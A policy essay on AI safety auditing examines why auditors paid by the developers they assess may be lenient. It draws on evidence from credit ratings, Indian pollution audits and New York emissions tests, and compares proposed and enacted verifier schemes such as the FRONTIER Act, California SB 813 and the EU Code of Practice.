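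LMArena also argued that private testing is good because it helps developers find their best model. The same applies to safety, since a developer that tests ten versions of a model and releases the safest is doing what the public would want. But the chosen version's score is probably too high, because luck helped it win. The solution is to test the chosen version again. In the earlier example, the unsafe model passes 58% of the time when only the best of five tests counts, but requiring it to pass one more independent test would cut that to 9%.

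Arena now does something similar. The policy in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, still lets developers test several anonymous versions and withdraw any of them. But if a version gathered its votes before release, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes come in.

Luck distorts rankings even when nobody shops for results, because the top-ranked model was probably lucky. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates that luck inflated the top score by more than one percentage point on 7 of 14 AI benchmarks. On 12 of them, the leader could not be reliably distinguished from at least one other model. A government or customer looking for the developer with the best published safety result would face the same problem.

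### Three theories of inflated ratings

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. In 2007 and 2008, many top-rated mortgage investments collapsed. Economists then tried to explain why the agencies had rated them so highly.

Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp showed in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009) that ratings could have been inflated even if every agency was honest. In their model, a seller sees several ratings of an investment and publishes the most favourable. If the investment is simple, the agencies roughly agree, so the seller gains little by shopping around. If it is complex, their estimates differ, and the published ratings are too high on average. Adding agencies makes this worse, just as adding tests does in the table above.

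This result depends on investors taking published ratings at face value. An investor who knew that the seller had bought five ratings and published one could take that into account. Readers of AI safety reports rarely know how many evaluators a developer approached, or what any unpublished evaluations showed.

A frontier model is more like a complex investment than a simple one. METR's analyses of Anthropic's acceleration gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, so a developer that could pick the analysis would have had a wide range of results to choose from.

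*The Credit Ratings Game* (2012), by Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro, models credit rating agencies that can lie. An agency earns its fee only if the seller of an investment likes the rating enough to buy it. The agency therefore weighs the fee against the future business it would lose if investors found out that it had inflated a rating. Suppose a favourable report on a dangerous AI model earns an auditor $1 million, and exposure would cost it $20 million in future profits. An auditor that cares only about money will write the report whenever the chance of exposure is below 5%.

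Inflating ratings is more profitable when readers trust them. If everybody can recognise a lenient auditor, its approval is worth little and nobody will pay much for it. Bolton and colleagues therefore expect more inflated ratings in a boom, when more investors take ratings on trust and few investments fail. They also find that investors may be better served by one agency than by two, because a seller that dislikes one agency's rating can buy another's.

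Credit rating agencies had long argued that the need to protect their reputations kept them honest. Jérôme Mathis, James McAndrews and Jean-Charles Rochet tested this argument in *Rating the Raters* (2009). In their model, it holds only if an agency earns enough of its income from business other than rating complex products. If complex products are its main source of income, the agency is sometimes too lenient, and it inflates every rating it can once investors trust it enough. This can produce a cycle in which an agency is strict while it builds trust, then exploits that trust, and loses it when the investments fail.

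By that logic, a specialist that depends on fees from frontier developers is a riskier choice of auditor than a firm with plenty of other work to lose. That other work has to come from different clients, because a consultancy that also sells services to the developer has even more reason to please it. A long record of honest reports would also be less reassuring than it seems, since a good reputation is what makes a dishonest report valuable. But the model assumes that the agency cares only about money, which doesn't describe many professional AI evaluators well.

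### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on how being paid by the audited company affects auditors comes from a randomised trial in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Plants with a high potential to pollute must commission an environmental audit every year. Each plant hires and pays its own auditor, who is supposed to visit three times, measure the pollution and report to the state regulator. For *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues sent independent technicians to repeat some of the measurements.

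They found that the ordinary system barely worked. Auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, and 73% were in a narrow band just below it. The technicians' measurements put only 19% of plants in that band and 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

Many auditors probably did not take all the measurements. Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant. The written rules looked strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for filing false reports.

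The trial covered 473 plants. For two years, Duflo and colleagues put about half of them under a new system that changed several things at once. They assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Technicians rechecked a fifth of the readings without warning. In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate 35,000.

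False reports of compliance fell by about 80% under the new system. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one. The improvement therefore came from the system, not from hiring better or more honest auditors.

Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this gap, and limiting the influence of the highest readings reduces the difference to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

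The worst polluters had good reason to respond. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit, and in the year before the trial it had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten. More honest audits might have done little to reduce pollution if nobody had acted on them. A developer that receives a bad AI safety report usually faces no comparable penalty.

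Because Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, they couldn't tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when they began paying auditors for accuracy, which suggests that the payments helped, but all auditors in the new system became eligible at the same time, so something else might have caused the jump. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. A plant could still bribe a randomly assigned auditor if nobody rechecked the readings, and an auditor whom plants could choose would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. Adopting only random assignment or pooled pay for AI evaluation therefore might not produce the same results.

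### More auditors to choose from

Competition improves quality in most markets, but it can make audits worse because the paying customer may leave a good auditor for a more lenient one. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied vehicle emissions tests in New York State and found that failing a car made its owner 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year. The state fixed the price of a test at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages could compete on leniency but not on price. They had a reason to be lenient, since a loyal customer might spend thousands of dollars a year on repairs.

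The data covered 28 million car tests at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. For each additional competitor within 0.2 miles, a facility's pass rate was about 0.07 percentage points higher. Since only 7% of cars failed, each competitor led a facility to pass about one in every hundred cars that should have failed. The effect was about the same when the analysis accounted for the car's age, model and mileage and for the neighbourhood.

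Bennett and colleagues checked whether areas with many garages had higher pass rates for reasons other than competition, such as garages learning tricks from their neighbours. They looked at facilities run by police departments, universities and utilities, which tested only their own vehicles and had no customers to lose. These facilities did not become more lenient when they had more garages nearby. Competition also had more effect on older models, whose results were easier to manipulate, and little effect on luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch.

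New garages were more lenient than established ones when they faced competition, perhaps because they had no regular customers yet. A new AI evaluator might be under similar pressure to get its first contracts. The American government could unintentionally add to this pressure if it introduced audit requirements faster than established evaluators could expand.

Even so, competition explains only part of the leniency. Earlier studies of older tests in California, Mexico and New York, cited by Bennett and colleagues, estimated that inspectors fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed. The effect of each additional competitor, one extra cheat in a hundred, is small by comparison. Limiting the number of auditors would leave most of the problem in place if customers could still punish their auditors for bad results.

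The evidence from credit ratings is harder to interpret. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated the American market until a third agency, Fitch, expanded. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Because Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, Becker and Milbourn (2011) could compare those industries in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*

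Where Fitch gained market share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings were less closely related to investors' own view of the risk, as shown by bond prices. S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting which companies would default on their debts. In one analysis, where Fitch had a small market share, companies that S&P rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe. Where Fitch had a large share, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

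Shopping doesn't explain this well, because Moody's and S&P rated over 99.95% of the corporate bonds that Fitch rated, so a company couldn't hide their opinions by going to Fitch. Becker and Milbourn think a likelier explanation is that competition reduced the agencies' future profits, which made a good reputation less valuable. In the earlier example, an auditor has a 10% chance of being exposed and losing $20 million in profits, so its expected loss from lying is $2 million and it turns down the $1 million. If new competitors reduce those profits to $8 million, its expected loss falls to $800,000, which is less than the $1 million it would gain by lying.

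Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) dispute the finding in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* They re-examined Fitch's growth and found no sign that it had inflated ratings once they allowed for hidden differences between industries. Evidence from abroad is closer to Becker and Milbourn's result. *market power and credit ratings globally and japan* (2023), a research summary from the Hong Kong university HKUST, reports that the global agencies were stricter where they had more market power. S&P gave Japanese companies higher ratings after a local rival won official recognition in the United States.

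*Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which studies ratings of government debt, suggests that a smaller agency, DBRS, used relatively lenient ratings to win business. But greater regulatory pressure seems to have weakened agencies' tendency to inflate ratings for this purpose.

*Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes a 2007 memo in which Raymond McDaniel, then chief executive of Moody's, wrote that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends" because issuers want high ratings and investors don't want downgrades. As the head of a dominant company, McDaniel had an obvious interest in blaming competition, but his point about investors is useful. Once they own a bond, they lose money if an agency accurately downgrades it. Anyone who has invested in an AI developer, or built a product on its model, is in a similar position.

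Competition between firms doesn't always lead to misconduct. Thanassoulis (2022) shows in a theoretical model that a market with many small firms can resist misconduct if firms respond to new competitors by specialising, or if the people who would have to carry out the wrongdoing react to it emotionally. Both conditions may hold in parts of AI evaluation. Apollo Research and SecureBio specialise in different dangers, so they don't compete for all the same work, and many evaluators would find it hard to approve a model that they thought could help cause a pandemic. An auditing firm with a broad range of services and no strong views about AI would have less of both protections.

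### Who wants a certificate

A lenient certificate may also attract untrustworthy companies. TRUSTe was an American company that sold privacy seals for websites to display. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011), the economist Benjamin Edelman compared sites with and without its seal, using separate safety ratings that covered dangers such as spyware and junk email. Certified sites were more than twice as likely to be rated untrustworthy as uncertified ones.

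The seal attracted dishonest sites rather than making sites worse, because dishonest sites had more to gain from looking trustworthy and TRUSTe did too little checking to keep them out. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 companies are careless, and 40% of the careless ones but only 20% of the careful ones apply for a certificate. If the certifier approves every applicant, 18% of certified companies are careless, compared with 8% of uncertified companies. If it rejects four out of five careless applicants, the figures become 4% and 11%, so a certificate once again suggests that a company is careful.

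Edelman found that BBBOnline, a rival scheme with somewhat stricter requirements, did seem to identify slightly better sites. A certifier paid by the companies it assesses can therefore produce useful information if it rejects enough applicants, though it loses fees by doing so.

There is no sign yet that the most careless AI developers are the most eager for outside testing. OpenAI and Anthropic work with many evaluators and were among the top-graded companies in the Future of Life Institute's July index. That comparison is partly circular, because the index gives credit for outside testing. It also comes from a time when developers gained little from testing except information and some good publicity. A certificate that protected its holder from lawsuits would be worth much more to a company that expected to be sued.

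### A simulated evaluator that sells access

No field experiment has varied how AI evaluators get paid. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation instead, in which six developers, an evaluator, a regulator, investors, news media and 51 groups of customers interact over 40 simulated months. The decisions of the developers, investors and regulator are made by language models in some runs and follow simple rules in others.

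Dave and colleagues modelled a captured evaluator as one that charged developers for each model they submitted. A developer could pay for several submissions and, as on Chatbot Arena, have only its best score count. Paying also gave the developer an early idea of what would score well on new tests. The researchers compared these runs with runs in which the evaluator sold nothing.

The researchers had expected market share to shift towards developers that invested in safety. In the two pairs of runs with language models, one developer gained about eight percentage points of the market while cutting its spending on safety. It appears to have gained because it made good use of the extra submissions. The share of budgets that developers spent on safety fell by about one percentage point on average, and test scores overstated customers' satisfaction by slightly more than before.

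Market concentration rose slightly in the 30 runs with simple rules, though chance could explain this, and fell slightly in the two runs with language models. The effects were small even though Dave and colleagues had removed the usual delay in reporting scores to show the mechanism at its strongest.

Two pairs of runs are too few to show how large these effects are, or even that they are real. The simulation also models product benchmarks rather than safety audits. It leaves out the main forces in the theories of ratings inflation, because its evaluator has no reputation to protect and no rivals. It therefore gives little reason to be more or less worried about paid auditors.

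### How far AI resembles these industries

At least one AI audit of this kind has already been disputed. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, hired a consultancy called ORCAA to audit it. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites the conflicting accounts of that audit as an example of what can go wrong when a company controls the publication of a consultant's work. A company may not even need to look for a lenient auditor if it can choose what the auditor examines. The paper also describes how Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, claimed perfect accuracy under a civil liberties group's testing method, although the main complaint against the company was about how it had collected people's photographs.

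Auditors of frontier AI have very few potential clients. A New York garage that failed an honest owner's car lost one customer out of hundreds, and garages still bent the rules. An AI auditor with five equally large clients would lose a fifth of its income if one left. However, developers don't have many evaluators to choose from either, particularly for specialised work such as biology. A developer that hired five evaluators in a row would struggle to keep that quiet in a field of a few hundred people, although confidentiality agreements might stop the evaluators from saying so publicly.

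Each report also draws more scrutiny when an auditor has only a few clients. Nobody outside Gujarat was likely to read a single textile plant's audit, while reporters and rival researchers go through the reports on each new frontier model. This scrutiny should make an outright lie riskier, but it does less to discourage a developer from withholding an unfavourable report that outsiders don't know exists.

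Rare failures are a bigger concern. In Gujarat, technicians could expose a false reading within a couple of weeks, but a bad credit rating may take years to discover. Becker and Milbourn point out that this slow feedback makes reputation a weak safeguard. It would be weaker still for an auditor that wrongly declared an AI model safe from catastrophic misuse. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, a 20% chance that a dangerous model causes visible harm, and a 50% chance that investigators trace the harm to the auditor's mistake. The overall chance of exposure is then 1%. With $20 million at stake, the auditor's expected loss is $200,000, far less than the $1 million fee. A large enough catastrophe might destroy the auditor's business anyway, so the threat of losing it would deter the auditor even less.

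Some mistakes about AI are discovered sooner than that. If an auditor says that users can't get past a model's safeguards with prompts, thousands of people will try on the day the model is released. A false assurance would last much longer if it concerned a danger that few people can test, such as help with biological weapons, or a model that the developer uses only internally.

AI also lacks settled measurements. Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant and a standard way of measuring it, so Duflo and colleagues could show that an auditor was wrong and pay other auditors for accurate readings. Two honest AI evaluators may reach different conclusions about the same model, and nobody can say for certain which is correct. That makes shopping for an evaluator more rewarding, as Skreta and Veldkamp's theory predicts, and it gives a lenient auditor an easy defence. On the other hand, there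 is no official pass yet for an AI developer to buy. The Gujarat auditors had an obvious number to aim for, and most of their false readings fell just below it.

The evidence from Gujarat and New York gives good reason to expect some leniency if developers choose and pay their auditors and nobody rechecks the work. The degree of leniency is uncertain, because money might matter less to evaluators who took the job out of concern about AI, and reporters give them credit for finding problems. The auditors in Gujarat had no comparable reward for reporting bad news until Duflo and colleagues offered them one. Auditors who worked under both the existing system and the experimental one became more truthful only at the plants that no longer paid them and where someone might check their readings.

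## Certification and licensed private verifiers

Several new laws and proposals let AI developers keep hiring their own auditors but require a government to approve the auditors first. These auditors, usually called independent verification organisations (IVOs), are private bodies licensed to check developers against safety outcomes the government sets. A developer that passes may get a certificate stating that it meets the standard.

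The threat of losing a licence can discourage an auditor from misreporting to keep a client, but whether it does depends on the rest of the audit scheme. Pollution auditors in Gujarat could lose their government certification for false reports, yet most still reported results that favoured the plants they audited.

### From standard to certificate

Certification first requires someone to write a standard. A developer that writes its own can make it easy to meet, and private verifiers that write competing standards may each try to make theirs the easiest. A government can set a more demanding standard, but if it knows too little to be precise, the verifier ends up deciding what the standard means.

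A government that licenses private verifiers can keep out incompetent or dishonest ones only if it can recognise them and is willing to withdraw their licences. If there are only three licensed verifiers, it may hesitate to drop one because the other two might not be able to take over the work.

The developer usually chooses and pays the verifier, so it can replace a strict one. Rules against paying for a particular result help only a little. A verifier that earns $1 million a year from a developer, regardless of its findings, still loses $5 million over five years if the developer is unhappy and switches to another verifier.

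The value of verification also depends on what the verifier examines. Suppose a developer tries 100 attacks on a model and releases it if fewer than 20 succeed. If 19 succeed, an auditor who checks only whether the developer followed this procedure will report that it did. Checking whether the procedure is good enough is more useful but much harder, because the auditor has to decide whether 19 successful attacks are too many.

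Finally, few developers will volunteer for certification unless it benefits them. But the more valuable the certificate is, the more a developer gains by finding a lenient verifier.

The table compares five schemes. The FRONTIER Act is a bill in the US Congress, and the California and Connecticut schemes are state laws. The EU's Code of Practice gives developers a way to comply with the AI Act. The White House Accord is a one-page agreement between President Trump and six companies.

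| | FRONTIER Act | California SB 813 | Connecticut pilot | EU Code of Practice | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status, December 2026 | Not law; introduced in July | Law since September | Law since May; pilot starts July 2027 | In force for companies that signed | Signed in September; not legally binding |
| Who writes the standard | Congress sets a general test; IVOs propose the methods | State agency sets criteria for IVOs; IVOs propose the methods | The state | Independent experts wrote the Code; developers set their own risk limits | Each company, with joint standards to follow |
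| Who approves the verifier | Commerce Department | Government Operations Agency | Department of Consumer Protection, up to five | Nobody licenses it; the Code sets qualifications | Nobody |
| Who picks and pays | Developer | Developer | Typically the developer | Developer | Developer |
| What the verifier examines | Whether protection against catastrophe is adequate | Controls needed to comply with state law | Compliance with state AI and privacy law | The model's most serious risks | Whether controls operate as intended |
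| Duty or benefit | Compulsory for the largest developers; no shield from lawsuits | Voluntary; an audit is relevant evidence in court | Voluntary; a certificate helps in court | Helps to show compliance with the AI Act | None beyond reputation |

### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would grant the strongest powers of the three American schemes that involve licensed verifiers, but it is only a bill. LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and shows the bill pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

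Under the bill, a developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years would have to hire an auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own safety framework. A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending would also have to retain a licensed IVO to judge whether the framework and safeguards were adequate. The IVO's work would also cover models the developer uses only internally.

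The bill comes closer than any safety framework to defining an acceptable level of risk. A model is acceptable if its anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. For example, a model with benefits worth $100 billion and a 1% chance of causing a $2 trillion catastrophe would pass, because the expected loss is $20 billion. An IVO that put the chance at 10% would expect a loss of $200 billion and fail the model. Nobody can measure that chance reliably, so two honest IVOs could easily disagree.

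The test also compares total benefits with total risk. A further $100 million safeguard that halved the 1% risk would prevent an expected $10 billion of harm, but the developer could pass without it because the benefits already outweigh the risk. A highly profitable model could therefore meet the standard without precautions that cost far less than the harm they would prevent, unless the regulations or the IVO's approved methods required them.

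The bill partly limits developers' ability to use competitors' models as an excuse. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already get in similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model, so a developer couldn't use that exception by pointing to a rival's chatbot. But another clause covers help with weapons only if that help is "not publicly available", and a developer might argue that a rival's model had already made it available.

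An IVO would have to report at least every six months and send each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time. A developer therefore couldn't commission five assessments from licensed IVOs and submit only the best. It could still look for a lenient IVO before signing, or replace a strict one later, since the bill sets no minimum contract term.

The developer would have 14 days to describe its response to the IVO's recommendations, and the IVO would then have seven days to judge whether that response was adequate. The bill provides fines of up to $1 million a day for refusing to retain an IVO or to give it access, but none for receiving a bad assessment. Regulations could require the developer to fix the problems. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model.

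An independent verification organisation (IVO) could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. It would have a defence if it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer ignored. This gives the IVO a reason to record the problems it finds. It might list every conceivable weakness to protect itself, which would make the serious ones harder to find.

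Under the bill, victims of a catastrophe could hardly ever sue the IVO. It would be immune except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, which the victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Few organisations might take on work that could bankrupt them without some protection, but this immunity means that a careless IVO risks losing its licence and future fees rather than having to pay for the harm. The bill doesn't give the developer a similar immunity.

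### California and Connecticut

California's SB 813 is much weaker. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets a state agency designate IVOs but doesn't require any developer to hire one. The agency must set its requirements by January 2028. The legislature passed a revised version of the bill in August 2026 and the governor signed it on 9 September, after Gabriel Weil, a law professor, had treated it as failed in July.

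A California independent verification organization (IVO) may charge the developer a reasonable market rate, but the payment can't depend on the result. The audits cover the internal controls needed to comply with state law. SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, lets developers write their own safety frameworks, so an audit could find full compliance with a weak framework. Working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies will advise the agency on standards, which gives developers a say in the rules for their own auditors.

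A companion law, AB 1405, will require all auditors doing this kind of work to register from January 2029. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, they can't evaluate their own earlier work or assign anyone who had significant responsibility for the subject of the audit at the developer during the previous 12 months. These rules would not exclude an auditor who hopes to work for the developer later.

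On 18 September the governor ordered the state to bring some of these deadlines forward by about a year. He also raised the possibility of placing IVOs inside frontier AI companies. BSA, a software trade group, had warned that SB 813 could cause California to diverge from international standards. If each state recognised different verifiers, a developer would face more audits and might more easily choose the state whose approval was cheapest to obtain.

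Connecticut's pilot is also voluntary. The state's consumer protection department may approve up to five verifiers, which will check compliance with state law on AI and data privacy, according to a Connecticut General Assembly (2026) analysis of the bill. BABL AI, an auditing company, says the pilot starts on 1 July 2027. A policy institute will evaluate the results, so Connecticut may produce the first real evidence on licensed AI verifiers. But the companies that volunteer may be more careful than those that don't, and checks on privacy law would show little about whether verifiers can detect a catastrophic danger.

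### The European Code and the White House Accord

The EU's Code of Practice has no licensed verifiers, but it makes outside testing nearly mandatory for the companies that sign. A signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test its model for systemic risks, the Code's term for the most serious dangers. The signatory is exempt if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early for evaluators, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none suitable.

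The second exception could reward a developer for offering poor terms, since low pay or tight confidentiality rules would discourage evaluators from applying. But a developer that uses the exception must account for the extra uncertainty when it assesses the model's risk, which should lead it to add safeguards. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act, so how strict this duty is will largely depend on how willing the European Commission is to question a developer's failed search for evaluators.

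The White House Accord of 29 September has four layers. Each company monitors its models with internal controls, and an internal team checks that the controls work. An independent external auditor or evaluator then assesses them, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", according to the National Law Review, but it creates no legal duty, penalty or supervising agency.

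CNA (2026) reported the deadlines that the White House announced on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, the companies are to form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce how they will put the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and the board committees will aim to meet to review compliance.

Companies must therefore hire auditors at least a month before the deadline for the standards they will apply. Hiring early might let a good auditor argue for a stricter standard, but it also lets a company pick the auditor whose ideas about the standard suit it best.

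According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the external auditor's task is to assess whether the controls "are operating as intended". If a company designs a filter to stop 90% of dangerous requests and it does so, the auditor could report success without deciding whether the other 10% matter.

The Accord doesn't specify who qualifies as an auditor, how independent auditors must be, what methods they should use, or whether anyone outside the company will see the report. Avani Desai, who runs the auditing firm Schellman, calls this a critical gap and points out that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of vastly different rigour (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Firms like hers would benefit from rules that favour accredited auditors, but the text of the Accord supports her criticism.

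Even so, the Accord may change what companies expect of one another. Six rivals have publicly promised to hire an auditor by the same date, so a company that fails to do so will be easy to identify, though one that hires a lenient auditor would be much harder to spot.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic want

OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal AI law on 2 June 2026 (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* cites the blueprint and proposals by Anthropic and Google DeepMind as support for independent verification, but adds that the companies and Congress have yet to settle what form verification should take. Fathom is a non-profit that campaigns for independent verification organisations (IVOs) and was the official source of California's bill.

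More recent ideas from OpenAI and Anthropic differ on when an outsider would check the companies. OpenAI reportedly wants leading developers to prove that they have adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed in September that evaluators work inside AI companies.

OpenAI's approach would create a checkpoint at which somebody could stop a developer. It would work poorly if the developer could decide whether it had reached the threshold, and Anthropic's uncertainty about its own research threshold shows how arguable that decision can be. Evaluators inside a company could see the developer approaching the threshold, and might notice a safeguard quietly switched off between formal reviews. But they would have no power to stop the developer, and they would work every day alongside the people whose work they had to judge. A law could combine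 the two approaches by requiring resident evaluators to report their findings to an authority that decides whether the developer may go ahead.

Both approaches also suit large companies. OpenAI's approach would hold its rivals to the same requirements as OpenAI, and Anthropic can afford to host six METR researchers, which a small developer might struggle to do.

### Certificates already on sale

AI companies can already buy several certificates and audit reports, but none of them establishes that a frontier model is safe from catastrophic misuse.

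ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. It covers policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and a process for improving them. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that Schellman had certified it under this standard. The certificate is evidence that Anthropic has an organised system for managing AI risks and that an accredited outsider has examined it. It doesn't show how well Claude resists a request for help with a biological weapon. A company could identify that danger, record it, assign someone to it and review progress every year while its safeguards remained too weak.

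SOC 2 is a type of report, not a certificate. An accounting firm examines a company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, over availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of processing. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a particular date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. A frontier developer's customers can use the report to judge whether their data is safe, though it doesn't measure what the model can do. It could also be relevant to theft of model weights, but only if the accountants examined the systems that store them.

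AIUC-1 comes closer because it involves testing how AI agents behave. Desai reports that the American accountants' institute and AIUC, the company behind the standard, now offer it together with SOC 2, with new tests every quarter. However, it certifies an agent product, not the underlying model. A customer-service agent might pass because its maker has limited its tools and filtered its answers. Someone using the same model without those restrictions could get very different results.

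If a developer passed all three kinds of assessment, a buyer would know that it has a risk-management process, reasonable security and a well-behaved agent. The buyer still wouldn't know whether the developer keeps a more dangerous model for internal use, or how the public model responds to an expert attacker.

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) argues that an audit needs public criteria precise enough for the auditor to reach an unambiguous opinion on each. Existing certificates can meet this condition because they mostly cover matters such as whether a company has written a policy or controls access to its systems. Nobody has agreed equally clear criteria for an acceptable risk of catastrophe. A certifier that wants reliable answers will therefore tend to assess policies and access controls rather than catastrophic risk, which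 matters more.

### New York's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test those tools for bias and to publish a summary. Lam and colleagues, several of whom work for BABL AI, have performed these audits.

The auditor mainly calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool selects 30% of men and 18% of women, the ratio for women is 0.6. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may keep using the tool. But American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, so publishing a ratio of 0.6 could lead to a lawsuit.

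For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers, or about 5%, and the required notices to job applicants from 13. Some of the employers without reports hadn't broken the law, because they didn't use a tool that it covered. Employers largely decide for themselves whether their tools are covered, so an outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer broke the law or was exempt.

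The city did little to detect non-compliance. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city's enforcement. City officials had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. Fines were also low, at $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, so an employer might reasonably prefer the fine to a damaging report.

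The FRONTIER Act would avoid part of this problem by using revenue, spending and computing power to decide which developers need an IVO, since developers can't easily reinterpret those measures. Its fines would also be far larger, and regulators would have only a handful of companies to monitor. But most employers in New York published nothing, even though the law there required only a few simple ratios. A reluctant company would find much more to dispute in a requirement to judge catastrophic risk.

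### Competition between licensed verifiers

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed the arrangement behind IVOs, which she called "regulatory markets". Developers would have to buy oversight from private regulators, which the government would license and hold to its safety goals. The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued for a version he calls "private governance", and Fathom turned it into model legislation. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) summarises their reasoning and disagrees with it.

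Supporters of licensed private verifiers argue that legislators understand frontier models less well than the companies building them, and that a test written into law may be useless a year later. Specialist verifiers, in their view, can pay for scarce expertise and change their methods as models change. A verifier that finds a cheaper or more accurate test can win business from the others, and developers get the same assurance for less money. In a statement carried by Webull, Fathom praised the FRONTIER Act for licensing competing verifiers instead of fixing one testing method in law.

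Licensing private verifiers works if they compete on how well or how cheaply they check compliance with a fixed standard. Weil expects them to compete on leniency instead, as credit rating agencies did. Supporters of independent verification organisations (IVOs) answer that the government can revoke the licence of any verifier that is too lenient. Weil replies that a government able to recognise leniency would need much of the expertise it was trying to hire from outside.

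A government needs fewer experts to check a sample of a verifier's work than to do all of that work itself. But it can't rely on accidents to show which verifiers are too lenient. Suppose each model approved by a strict verifier has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and each model approved by a lenient one has a 2% chance. If each verifier covers five models for five years, the strict one has a 78% chance of a clean record and the lenient one has a 60% chance, so a clean record is weak evidence that a verifier is strict. The government would have to judge verifiers on their methods and on smaller failures, such as safeguards that users broke soon after release.

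### What a liability shield rewards

Developers would most like a certificate to protect them from lawsuits. The March 2025 version of SB 813 would have given certified developers civil immunity for harms their AI caused, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). Private certifiers would also have written the standards, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author. By May, the immunity had become a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, which meant a court would assume the developer had been careful unless the victim proved otherwise (California Senate Appropriations Committee, *SB 813*, 2025). Under the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit.

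Weil objects that a shield gives a developer a reason to do only what earns the certificate, when it would otherwise have looked for any worthwhile way to reduce risk. Suppose a certificate requires a developer to fix one danger but doesn't mention a second, which causes expected harm of $60 million and would cost $20 million to fix. The table shows the damages a certified developer would expect to pay if it left the second danger alone. The victims' chances of winning are invented.

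| Legal effect of the certificate | Victims' chance of winning | Expected damages | Does fixing the danger save money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $60 million | Yes |
| Evidence of care | 80% | $48 million | Yes |
| Presumption of care | 25% | $15 million | No |
| Immunity | 0% | $0 | No |

California's successive amendments therefore left developers with more reason to address dangers that the certificate misses. Frontier AI is likely to have many such dangers, because models gain new abilities faster than anyone can write standards for them.

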